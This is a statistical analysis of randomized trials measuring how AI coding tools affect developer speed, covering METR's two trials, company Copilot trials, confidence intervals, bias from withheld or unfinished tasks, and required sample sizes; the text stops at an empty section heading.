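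| Spread of AI's effect across developers (τ) | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.079 | 2% to 39% more time |
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 1% to 40% more time |
| 0.2 | 0.096 | 1% less to 44% more time |
| 0.5 | 0.157 | 12% less to 62% more time |

The slowdown stops being significant at a τ of about 0.15. That much variation is not extreme. With it, AI would increase the time taken by between 2% and 38% for about two thirds of developers. With so few developers, the 1.96 used to calculate the interval should also rise to about 2.13, which alone would reduce the lower end from 2% to under 1%.

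Becker and Rush also tried standard errors clustered by developer, including versions corrected for small numbers of clusters, and report similar intervals. Clustered standard errors would usually be larger if AI's effect differed greatly among the 16 developers, so the similar intervals are some evidence that it didn't. They also tried a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample of developers from the 16 and then new tasks from each, to see how much the estimate varies. The bootstrap interval was somewhat wider, but part of the extra width is artificial because drawing twice counts some of the noise between tasks twice.

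The estimates for individual developers are too imprecise to show how much the effect varies. Twelve of the 16 were slower with AI, and Becker and Rush write that they estimate AI sped up some developers. But a typical developer did about 15 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 0.31. If AI slowed every developer by exactly 19%, about three in ten would still appear faster by chance, and four of the 16 did. A crude test of whether AI had any effect treats each developer as a single observation. If AI made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time.

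*Are developers finally out of a job* (Recht, 2025), a critique from the day after the paper's release, makes the related objection that the regression has a single β and so assumes AI has the same effect on everyone. With random assignment, though, β still estimates an average effect when the true effects differ, so the assumption is a bigger problem for claims about other developers than for the average among those in the trial.

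Recht's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that developers knew which tasks allowed AI and chose the order in which to do them. Practice or tiredness from one task can carry over to the next, so the times aren't independent. If developers did the tasks without AI while they were fresh and left the others for later, work with AI would also look slower than it was, and no adjustment to the standard error would correct that bias. Becker and Rush heard no reports of developers doing this but say they can't fully rule it out. Recht would have preferred to see only the average and standard deviation of times in each condition.

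The effect in other settings is even less certain. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, an independent reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, starts from the same effect of 0.174 and standard error of 0.080, then assumes that results vary between studies as much as they do in collections of medical or economic trials. Under that assumption, the probability that AI slows developers down on average, across all the settings a study might have chosen, is between 66% and 79%. In one version, the average effect could be anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. The width of that range comes almost entirely from the assumption, because a single trial provides no information about how much results vary between trials. The reanalysis is still a fair reason not to apply the 2% to 39% interval to other kinds of software work.

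### How the estimate changes under other analyses

Tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, well above the published 19%. Most of the gap arose because random assignment happened to put longer tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes without AI for the tasks that later allowed it, and 106 minutes for the others. That difference is well within chance (P = 0.28), but it means the tasks with AI were expected to take about 9% longer even without it. Dividing out this difference reduces the 34% to about 22%, close to the regression estimate. The summary Recht would have preferred makes AI look worse because it omits this correction.

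Becker and Rush also repeated the analysis with different data and assumptions:

| Analysis | Extra time with AI |
|---|---|
| Main regression | 19% |
| Ratio of average times, no forecasts | 34% |
| Without 25 early tasks that METR randomized in blocks | 20% |
| Length of screen recordings instead of reported time | 25% |
| Only developers using similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Only developers who finished every assigned task | 21% |
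| Only developers who finished every task without AI | 42% |
| Missing review times filled in with extreme values | 14% or 23% |

The screen recordings are a useful check on self-reported time. For the tasks with recordings, self-reported times gave a slowdown of 24%, close to the slowdown measured from the recordings.

The last row covers 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the study. For the main result, Becker and Rush gave these tasks the average time that others in the same condition needed after review, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. As a test, they assumed an hour for one condition and none for the other, then the reverse. The estimate stayed positive both times, but 14% more time would not be statistically significant with a standard error of 0.079.

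Unfinished work could also have biased the comparison. Developers failed to complete 13 tasks they had committed to, 7 without AI and 6 with it. They deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task proved too hard. If they had given up on hard tasks more readily when they couldn't use AI, the remaining tasks without AI would have been easier, making work with AI look slower by comparison. Becker and Rush reviewed the dropped tasks, asked the developers about them, and found no sign of this. Missing tasks became a much more serious problem in METR's follow-up trial later in 2025.

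These checks make it unlikely that one questionable choice produced the slowdown. They are much weaker evidence against luck, because nearly all of them use the same random assignment of tasks. If the tasks with AI happened to be harder in ways the forecasts missed, all of the estimates would be too high.

### The forecasts are easier to reject than zero

Before each task, developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and on average they expected AI to save 24% of the time. After the study, they believed it had saved them 20%. METR also described the trial to 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts, offered to pay them for accuracy and asked them to predict the result. The table shows how far each of these figures lies from the trial's estimate:

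| Prediction or belief | Change in time | Distance from the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes no difference | 0% | 2.2 standard errors |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less | 5.0 standard errors |
| Developers, before each task | 24% less | 5.7 standard errors |
| Machine learning experts | 38% less | 8.3 standard errors |
| Economics experts | 39% less | 8.5 standard errors |

If the developers' forecast had been right, the trial would have had about a 94% chance of detecting the saving. It would almost certainly have detected the savings the experts predicted. The confidence interval excludes all four figures by a wide margin.

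This conclusion would hold even if the true standard error were twice as large. The slowdown would then have a P value of about 0.27, but the developers' forecast would still be 2.8 standard errors from the estimate. The objection that 16 people may not be typical also hardly applies here, because the developers were predicting their own times on these same tasks and the experts were predicting the result of this trial.

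A bias would also have to be very large for the forecasts to be right. If AI really saved 24% of the time, something else must have made the tasks with AI take 57% longer relative to the others. Tiredness or dropped tasks might plausibly make a null effect look like a 19% slowdown, but they could hardly make a 24% saving look like one.

In an article about how it presented the trial, METR makes the same distinction. It considered leading with the finding that developers overestimate the speedup, because the evidence for that was stronger and seemed more likely to hold in other settings. It put the slowdown in the main chart's title anyway, because it was confident in the measurement and thought that mentioning only the overestimate would undersell its findings. Recht, who thinks the error bars are made up, also concludes from the trial that people are far too optimistic about AI's productivity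 gains.

The developers could forecast fairly well which tasks would take longer, as the correlations of about 0.6 show. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and working with it for weeks barely changed their estimate. Surveys that ask developers how much time AI saves them may therefore be off by more than the size of the effect itself.

### Why the subgroups explain little

Becker and Rush examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown, using interviews, recordings and comparisons between subgroups. They conclude that five probably contributed, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the size of those projects. But they strongly caution against relying on any single piece of this evidence, because the trial lacked the statistical power for many subgroup comparisons.

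The trial had little power to detect differences in AI's effect between groups of tasks. Comparing the effect between two equal halves of the tasks doubles the standard error to about 0.16. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if AI had no effect on completion time in one half and increased it by 56% in the other. Some comparisons had even less data. The finding that AI slowed developers more on familiar work uses only tasks from the later part of the study, because METR didn't start asking how familiar developers were with each type of task until halfway through. When Becker and Rush estimated the effect separately by month, the intervals for January and May extended to about 1,800% more time.

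Looking at many subgroups also makes false patterns likely. With 21 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, there would be a 66% chance of at least one significant result. This doesn't exactly describe what Becker and Rush did, because much of the evidence for the 21 explanations is qualitative, but anyone who searches their charts for a group that AI helped faces the same problem.

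Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before the trial, so inexperience could explain the slowdown. Becker and Rush found little sign that practice helped during the first 50 hours of use. Beyond 50 hours, tasks took about 25% less time with AI, which could suggest that the tool saves time once people have learned to use it.

However, that group contained only one developer. Even if this person had 28 tasks, the most of anyone in the trial, the interval would run from about 53% less time to 19% more. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours beforehand. AI had slowed this person down, and adding their tasks to the group moves its estimate from a time saving of 25% to roughly zero.

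## METR's late-2025 trial and the tasks missing from it

In August 2025, METR began a second trial to find out whether newer AI tools had changed the result. As before, developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Fifty-seven developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new ones, supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The new developers' projects were more varied and included smaller and younger ones. METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

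On 24 February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that tasks took somewhat less time with AI, but they considered the data an unreliable guide to AI's current effect. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and many who did take part kept some of their tasks out of the trial.

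### What the numbers say if nothing is missing

METR gives separate estimates for the returning and new developers. The standard errors, minimum detectable effects and combined row in this table are calculated from its published intervals:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Standard error (log scale) | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 0.144 | 33% less |
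| 47 new | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 0.063 | 16% less |
| Combined | 6% less | 16% less to 5% more | 0.058 | 15% less |

For the returning developers, the interval runs from 0.62 to 1.09 times the time taken without AI. The logarithms of these ratios are −0.478 and 0.086. Dividing the difference between them, 0.564, by 3.92 gives the standard error of 0.144. In the combined row, inverse-variance weighting gives the new developers 84% of the weight.

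None of the three estimates is statistically significant. If AI cut task time by 20%, the data from returning developers had about a 34% chance of detecting it, compared with 94% for the data from new developers. The difference between the two groups' estimates could also easily be due to chance (P = 0.32).

METR describes the result for returning developers as "a speedup of -18%", meaning 18% less time. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) corrected posts claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. The 18% figure comes from only 10 people, and its interval includes a slowdown.

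The combined estimate is more precise than the first trial's, but the gain is smaller than expected from the number of tasks. 800 tasks as predictable as the first trial's 246 would have given a standard error of about 0.044 instead of 0.058. Each task therefore provided a little over half as much information as one in the first trial. More varied projects and less reliable time records could both have contributed.

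### How withheld tasks can move the truth outside the interval

The new developers' interval would rule out a time saving of more than 15% if chance were the only source of error, but the developers also chose which tasks to submit. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

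Developers held these tasks back before METR randomly assigned the rest, so the comparison between submitted tasks with and without AI is still fair. But it doesn't measure AI's effect on the tasks developers held back.

Suppose AI cuts the time on submitted tasks by 4%, as the new developers' estimate suggests, but helps much more with the withheld ones. The table shows the average time saving across all of the developers' tasks, calculated on the log scale:

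| Share of tasks withheld | AI halves the time on withheld tasks | AI cuts the time on withheld tasks by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 14% |
| 10% | 10% | 23% |
| 20% | 16% | 39% |
| 30% | 21% | 51% |

The published interval excludes average time savings above 15%. If AI halves the time on withheld tasks, developers would have to withhold just under a fifth of their tasks for the true average saving to exceed 15%. If the withheld tasks are all like the one that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2, withholding about one task in twenty would be enough.

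A larger trial would not help. With four times as many tasks, the new developers' interval would narrow to between 10% less time and 2% more time, and would exclude the true average in even more of these cases.

The size of the bias is unknown because the survey didn't measure how many tasks each developer withheld, only how many developers withheld any. METR thinks the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias. If 40% of developers each withheld 30% of their tasks, and AI halved the time on those tasks, the true average time saving would be 11%, which is inside the interval.

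METR also concludes that its estimates probably understate AI's benefit. That is plausible, but it assumes that AI helps most with the tasks developers least wanted to do without it. Developers in the first trial expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but it slowed them down, so their expectations are not a reliable guide. The same uncertainty applies to the developers who refused to take part, because METR attributes their refusal mainly to higher expectations of AI, though it thinks the pay cut contributed.

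Even if developers had withheld no tasks, the measured gain would depend on which tasks are counted. In a later note, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day. AI halves the time per pull request, and the engineer switches to four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. If the engineer chooses tasks sensibly, the value of the work rises by somewhere between 33% and 50%.

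The range widens as the speedup on some tasks grows. If pull requests had taken five hours each and now take one, METR puts the overall speedup at 67% for the old mix of tasks and 200% for the new one. Developers in METR's trials chose their tasks knowing that they might have to do them without AI, so their lists probably fall between the two mixes. In its report on a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) notes that this makes both trials harder to interpret.

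### Unfinished tasks and overlapping work

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI. One finished none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without it. Unfinished tasks are a more basic problem than withheld ones, because they drop out after random assignment and bias the comparison itself. If the tasks abandoned without AI are mostly hard ones, AI looks less helpful than it is.

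Even a few abandoned tasks can change the estimate. Suppose log times, after adjusting for forecasts, vary as much as they did in the first trial, and developers abandon the slowest 5% of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The remaining tasks would then take about 6% less time on average, enough to make a true saving of 12% look like the combined estimate of 6%.

Coding agents also made working time harder to record. A developer can start an agent on one task and do something unrelated while it runs. If a task takes 30 minutes of attention and an hour of waiting, its recorded time is either 30 or 90 minutes, depending on whether the developer counts the waiting. Counting it would make AI look slow even if the developer finished a second task in the meantime.

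METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of work with the coding agent Claude Code by seven of its technical staff, and found indirect evidence that trials in which developers do one task at a time may understate what AI can do. The person with the largest estimated time saving ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. With only seven people, however, the pattern could reflect other differences between them, and the extra tasks done in parallel may have been less valuable.

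Developers also told METR that the quality of their finished work sometimes differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Task time doesn't measure that difference.

One possible bias makes AI look better. *cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that engineers who depend on AI are now slower without it than engineers were before AI tools existed. It describes a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 and now takes 20. If developers had become 10% slower at unaided work and AI now saved them 6% of their time, they would still be about 3% slower than they used to be. The trial would correctly measure how much they lose by working without AI today, but not how much they have gained since before they had it.

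### Whether the change from a slowdown to a speedup exceeds chance

The estimate for the first trial was 19% more time, and for the developers who came back it was 18% less. On the log scale, these are 0.174 (standard error 0.079) and −0.198 (standard error 0.144). If the errors in the two trials are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √(0.079² + 0.144²) = 0.164

The difference of 0.372 is about 2.3 standard errors (P = 0.02), so it is statistically significant even though the later estimate isn't significant by itself. It means that the ratio of task time with AI to task time without it fell by about 31%, with an interval from 5% to 50%.

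But the first estimate describes all 16 original developers, and only 10 returned. If AI had slowed those 10 less than the other 6, they changed less than the calculation implies. Suppose the first trial's estimate for those 10 was 10% more time with AI, with a standard error of 0.10 because they did fewer tasks than the full group. The P value for the change would then be about 0.10. Comparing the same 10 people in both trials would be a better test, because lasting differences in how much AI helps each person would cancel out. METR has published the data from both trials, so anyone could make this comparison.

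Selection biases the comparison in both directions. Withheld tasks probably make the later saving look too small, so the true change could be larger. But the slowdown in the first trial was only just statistically significant, so it was likely somewhat exaggerated, which would make the change look too large.

The calculation also assumes that the trials differed only in AI's effect and by chance. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* assumes that results vary widely between trials, and finds that the first result was compatible with large speedups even without any progress in AI. Far less variation would make the change no longer significant. A standard deviation of about 7% in the true average effect between trials would be enough. Two trials by the same organisation with some of the same people should vary less than trials in general, but pay and the choice of tasks both changed.

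METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. It bases this mainly on conversations with participants and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Better tools may not be the only cause of any increase, since developers may also have got better at using AI or worse at working without it.

### Looking for larger effects in the remaining data

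TFD, an Effective Altruism Forum user, used METR's public data to look for tasks and developers that AI helped more than others. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates an overall time saving of 6%, which matches the combined figure above. The estimated saving is 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% for the rest.

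One would expect a difference in this direction if developers can tell where AI helps, but the evidence for it is very weak. The post gives no standard errors. Even if the two kinds of task were equally common, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.12 on the log scale, and the difference between 12% and 5% is only 0.08. TFD also tried different cutoffs and preferred one that gave a larger difference, to see how much selection might matter.

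Estimates for individual developers go up to a 25% saving. The statistical model pulls each person's result towards the average, which makes the top figure more believable than a raw estimate. Raw estimates would be almost useless because, with about 14 tasks per person, the highest of the 57 would typically show a saving of more than 50% by chance, even if AI had the same effect on everyone.

TFD then makes a rough allowance for missing data by assuming that half of the tasks and developers are missing, and that the missing ones resemble those with the larger estimated savings. This gives an overall saving of 20%, which is outside the combined interval. TFD chose values that favour a large speedup and says the figure isn't a best guess. It isn't an upper limit either, because the submitted tasks can't be used to estimate how much AI helps with the ones that developers refused to submit.

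### METR's alternatives and their cost in precision

METR lists six ways to continue the research, three of which are new kinds of experiment. The first is to run shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, so that more people agree to work without AI. At the earlier rate of $150 an hour, the same budget would buy a third as many hours. That would raise the standard error by a factor of √3, and the minimum detectable effect for the combined estimate would grow from a 15% reduction in time to about 25%.

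Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks. But METR expects more of them to refuse to take part, and notes that the design has less statistical power. If differences between developers accounted for 10% of the variation in task times, the standard error would rise by about half with 57 developers doing 14 tasks each. Restoring the precision would take more than twice as many developers.

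METR could also give everyone the same task, as Google did, so that developers could not withhold tasks. But if each of the 57 developers did one task, and their times varied as much as those of Google's engineers, the minimum detectable effect would be about a 40% reduction in time.

METR has since tried a version of this design in which nobody has to work without AI. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed multiple of 1.8. This result compares a newer model with an older one on a single task, so it isn't comparable to the 18% or 4% savings,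 which compare AI with no AI.

The other three options are observational data, questionnaires and tests of what AI agents can do alone. These can be much cheaper than trials, which METR expects to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. Their weakness is bias. For its analysis of Claude Code records, METR had a language model estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, and found time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. It treats these as soft upper bounds, because people use the agent where they expect it to help and sometimes for work they would otherwise skip. In eight pull requests checked from one staff member, such optional work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

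Between February and April 2026, 349 people answered the questionnaire, reporting that AI made them a median of 3 times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

METR also studied AI's effect on research at Anthropic, without random assignment. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That interval covers uncertainty about how fast the scores rose, while the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration depends on METR's judgement of other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI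 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check that judgement.

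## The trials side by side and the samples that smaller speedups need

This table converts every trial's estimate to a speed multiple, so 1 means no effect and anything below 1 is a slowdown.

| Trial | Developers | Unit assigned | Outcome | Speed multiple | 95% confidence interval | Minimum detectable multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot laboratory | 95 | Developers | Time on one task | 2.26 | 1.3 to 9 | 1.9 |
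| Microsoft | 1,521 | Developers and teams | Pull requests | 1.27 | 1.02 to 1.53 | 1.4 |
| Accenture | 316 | Developers | Pull requests | 1.18 | 0.81 to 1.55 | 1.5 |
| Fortune 100 company | 3,030 | Teams | Pull requests | 1.54 | 0.70 to 2.38 | 2.2 |
| Three companies pooled | 4,867 | Mixed | Pull requests | 1.26 | 1.06 to 1.46 | 1.3 |
| Google | 96 | Developers | Time on one task | 1.27 | 0.97 to 1.67 | 1.5 |
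| METR, early 2025 | 16 | Tasks | Time per task | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 | 1.25 |
| METR, late 2025, returning | 10 | Tasks | Time per task | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 | 1.5 |
| METR, late 2025, new | 47 | Tasks | Time per task | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 | 1.2 |

METR's 47 new developers gave the most precise estimate in the table, and the manufacturer's 3,030 gave one of the least precise.

The rows also show slightly different effects. The company estimates are for developers who used Copilot because they were offered it, while METR's are for tasks where AI was allowed, whether or not developers used it.

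### Which speedups each trial could detect or exclude

The next table gives each trial's statistical power at four possible true speed multiples. The last column shows which of the four lie outside the trial's confidence interval.

| Trial | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 | Excluded by the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot laboratory | 8% | 21% | 48% | 82% | 1.1, 1.25 |
| Microsoft | 12% | 49% | 97% | >99% | 2 |
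| Accenture | 8% | 27% | 76% | >99% | 2 |
| Fortune 100 company | 6% | 9% | 22% | 65% | None |
| Three companies pooled | 16% | 68% | >99% | >99% | 1.5, 2 |
| Google | 10% | 35% | 82% | >99% | 2 |
| METR, early 2025 | 23% | 81% | >99% | >99% | All four |
| METR, late 2025, returning | 10% | 34% | 80% | >99% | 2 |
| METR, late 2025, new | 32% | 94% | >99% | >99% | 1.25, 1.5, 2 |

None of the trials could reliably detect a speed multiple of 1.1, which would give a company with 1,000 developers the equivalent of 100 more. Only METR's early trial and its data from new developers had at least 80% power to detect a multiple of 1.25. At 1.5, the Microsoft and Google trials, METR's data from returning developers and the pooled analysis also had that much power, and the Accenture trial fell just short. Every trial except the manufacturer's could reliably detect a doubling of speed.

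The Copilot laboratory result narrowly excludes a speedup of 1.25, and the pooled company estimate narrowly excludes 1.5. METR's early result excludes even 1.1, since its whole interval lies below 1.

The exclusions for METR's late-2025 trial apply only to the tasks developers submitted, because developers withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

### When more pull requests mean more speed

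An increase in the number of pull requests equals an increase in speed only if the average size of a pull request stays the same. If using Copilot made pull requests 10% smaller, the pooled gain of 26% would represent only 13% more work (1.26 × 0.9 = 1.13). If it made them about 21% smaller, there would be no gain. If developers instead put more work into each pull request, the count would understate the gain.

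Cui and colleagues argue that the scope of a pull request within an organisation probably stays fairly stable, because norms and conventions shape it. Becker and Rush are less confident, because developers with AI may split the same work into more pull requests.

The published figures can't show whether Copilot made pull requests smaller. At Microsoft, pull requests rose by an estimated 27% and commits by 18%, so commits per pull request fell by about 7%. Smaller pull requests would produce that pattern, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that the fall was real, and commits vary in how much work they contain. A more direct check would be to estimate Copilot's effect on the number of files changed per pull request. Microsoft's data include that number, and Cui and colleagues used it to adjust their count of conflicting code changes for size.

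Even if the size stays constant, the company multiples also cover meetings, review and other work that a coding tool may not speed up, so they aren't directly comparable with the multiple for Google's task.

### Whether the trials disagree

No single speed multiple falls within all of the intervals, because the Copilot laboratory interval starts at about 1.27 and the interval for METR's early trial ends at 0.98. Google's result and METR's early one also differ by more than chance would normally produce.

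Google's adjusted estimate is −0.24 on the log scale, with a standard error of 0.138 calculated from its published interval. METR's early estimate is 0.174, with a standard error of 0.079:

Difference in standard errors = (0.174 + 0.24) / √(0.138² + 0.079²) = 2.6

The ratio of time with AI to time without it was 51% higher in METR's trial than in Google's, with an interval from 11% to 106% and a P value of about 0.009.

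Both results could be right, because the trials measured AI's effect on different work. Google's engineers edited code they had never seen, while METR's developers knew their projects well. Becker and Rush write that the slowdown they found is consistent with substantial speedups on unfamiliar code or small new projects. Tools and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that familiarity explains the gap.

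The five estimates based on task time differ by more than chance would normally produce. Cochran's Q, the test used earlier for the three companies, is about 17.5 on 4 degrees of freedom (P = 0.002), using the rough log-scale standard error of 0.29 for the Copilot laboratory experiment. Q compares all the estimates at once, which avoids exaggerating the disagreement by picking one striking pair from many. The P value is approximate, partly because 10 developers took part in both METR trials.

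Most of the disagreement comes from the largest speedup, in the Copilot laboratory experiment, and the only slowdown, in METR's early trial. Without those two, Q falls to 2.4 on 2 degrees of freedom (P = 0.31). The remaining three estimates are compatible with one common effect, but they are too few and too imprecise to show that there is one.

The pooled company estimate also differs from METR's early result by about 3.5 standard errors. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and a change in the size of pull requests could account for part of it.

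#### Google's estimate against the laboratory result

Whether Google's 21% time reduction is "significantly smaller" than the Copilot experiment's 56%, as Paradis and colleagues write in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, depends on how one makes the comparison:

| Method | Difference in standard errors | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Log scale, treating the 56% as exact | 4.2 | <0.001 |
| Percentage points, counting both margins of error | 1.7 | 0.09 |
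| Log scale, both margins, equal spread in minutes | 1.8 | 0.08 |
| Log scale, both margins, equal spread in percentage terms | 2.2 | 0.03 |

The first method is to check only whether 56% lies outside Google's interval. It lies far outside, but the method is wrong because it ignores the uncertainty in the 56%, which is the less certain of the two numbers.

The last two rows make different assumptions about how much completion times varied in the laboratory experiment. If the spread in minutes was the same in both groups, it was large relative to the Copilot users' lower average, and the estimate is very imprecise on the log scale. If the spread was the same percentage of each group's average, the estimate is more precise and the difference becomes statistically significant. Peng and colleagues' published figures don't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

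Paradis and colleagues also say that their estimate "aligns with" the 26% gain in the company trials. The speed multiples are almost identical, at 1.27 and 1.26, but this is mostly luck, because both have wide intervals and the true multiples could easily differ by a third.

#### Disagreement in the wider literature

The studies in the meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues vary even more. The estimated variance of true effects between studies is 0.22. Its square root, 0.47 standard deviations, is larger than the average effect of 0.33.

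Based on these figures, the true effect in a new study from the same population could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.6 and 1.3 standard deviations. If task times varied as much as they did at Google, tasks could take anywhere from 53% more time with AI to 59% less. The published interval of 0.09 to 0.58 is much narrower because it describes only the average effect across studies.

Maier and colleagues also found that less precise studies tended to report larger effects. The software trials show the same pattern. The laboratory experiment and the manufacturer's trial produced the largest estimates, with the least precision relative to their size, while the estimates from METR's early trial and from its new developers were the smallest and most precise.

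One possible reason is that small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Another is that small studies more often use short, self-contained tasks, on which AI may really help more. Maier and colleagues think the differences are real, because a standard method for estimating missing studies did not indicate any. That method works poorly when true effects vary this much, so selective publication remains possible. Studies with a lower risk of bias also had a smaller average effect, 0.08 against 0.50 for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.089).

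The first well-known estimate, from the Copilot laboratory experiment, has not proved typical. Michels and colleagues note that every later extension to a broader population found a smaller effect.

Measured gains haven't clearly risen as the tools have improved, either. When Maier and colleagues added studies in order of publication from 2022 to 2025, the average effect settled at a modest gain. They suggest that the capability of AI models may not be the main influence on productivity. But a running average combines each new result with all the earlier ones, so it would be slow to show a recent improvement, and few of the studies tested coding agents.

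### Two other randomized trials

*Echoes of AI* tested whether code written with AI help is easier or harder for the next developer to work on. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each new participant a solution written with or without AI help, and the participants extended it without AI.

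In the second phase, the median time was 136 minutes for people who extended AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the others. *Echoes of AI* reports this difference as 37 minutes less, with a 95% interval from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more (P = 0.56). As a percentage of 173 minutes, that is 21% less time, with a rough interval from 52% less to 22% more. The result is compatible with AI-assisted code being much easier to maintain or noticeably harder.

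The researchers had planned for 128 people in this phase to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, but only 75 finished. That gave them 80% power for differences of at least about 0.66 standard deviations. If times varied as much as they did at Google, this would be a 37% reduction in time, or a speed multiple of about 1.6. The true precision may be somewhat worse, because some participants extended the same solution and the analysis treated them as independent. Almost half of all participants in the two phases took breaks, so the researchers replaced many recorded times with people's own estimates.

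*Echoes of AI* also reports that AI cut the median time in the first phase by 30.7%, but the researchers didn't randomize that comparison. They put people who preferred working with AI in the AI group. The 30.7% therefore doesn't belong beside the trial estimates, even though the study contains a randomized trial.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned AI use to 52 software developers during a learning task. According to the summary in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), AI did not significantly improve completion time, and those who had used it scored 17% lower on a later test without AI (P = 0.010). If task times varied as much as in Google's trial, the minimum detectable effect with 52 people would be about a 41% reduction in time, or a speed multiple of 1.7. The trial could therefore easily have missed a useful time saving.

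Both trials differ somewhat from those in the main table in what they measure. One measured how earlier AI use affected someone else's work, and the other studied people who were learning as well as trying to finish.

### How many developers or tasks a smaller speedup needs

The formula for the minimum detectable effect can be turned around to give the sample a trial needs. For two groups of equal size:

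N = 4 × (2.8 × σ / δ)²

N is the total number of developers or tasks, σ is the standard deviation of log time, and δ is the effect to detect on the log scale. σ was 0.69 in Google's trial and, after adjusting for developers' forecasts, 0.62 in METR's early trial. For a 10% reduction in time, δ is 0.105, and with Google's σ the formula gives an N of about 1,350.

| Time reduction | Speed multiple | Developers needed, one task each (Google's variation) | Tasks needed (METR's variation) |
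|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 5,700 | 4,600 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1,350 | 1,100 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 300 | 240 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 92 | 74 |
| 50% | 2 | 32 | 26 |

Because δ is squared, halving the detectable effect quadruples the required sample. The increases in the table are slightly larger, for example from 300 developers to 1,350, because a 10% reduction is a little less than half of a 20% reduction on the log scale. The smallest samples in the table are slightly too low because the multiplier of 2.8 rises when there are few participants. For example, a trial would need about 34 developers instead of 32 to detect a doubling in speed.

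Based on this table, Google's trial had about enough engineers (96) to detect a multiple of 1.5, and METR's had about enough tasks (246) to detect a multiple of 1.25. Google would have needed 14 times as many engineers to detect a 10% reduction.

The cost rises in proportion to the number of tasks. At two hours per task and METR's early rate of $150 an hour, developers' pay comes to about $72,000 for 240 tasks, $330,000 for 1,100 and $1.4 million for 4,600.

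Adding tasks also helps only up to a point if the aim is to learn about developers in general. If AI's true effect varied between developers with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, a trial with 16 developers could never reliably detect an average reduction smaller than about 13%, however many tasks they did. Detecting a 10% reduction would take about 100 developers doing 15 tasks each, or 1,500 tasks in total, instead of 1,100.

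A trial that measures pull requests needs far more developers when few of them use the tool. With the precision of Microsoft's weighted analysis, detecting a 10% gain would take nearly 20,000 developers. If everyone in the treatment group had used Copilot from the start and nobody in the control group had, about 1,750 developers followed for 29 weeks would have been enough. A company would do better to make sure that developers already assigned the tool use it before recruiting thousands more.

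Tracking progress from year to year is even harder. The difference between two separate trials is more uncertain than either result, so if times varied as much as in Google's trial, detecting that this year's tool saves 10% more time than last year's would take two trials of about 2,700 developers each. A single trial that randomly assigned developers to the old tool or the new one would need only 1,350 in total. Nobody would have to work without AI, but the trial wouldn't show how much either tool helps compared with none.

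### Faster coding and faster research

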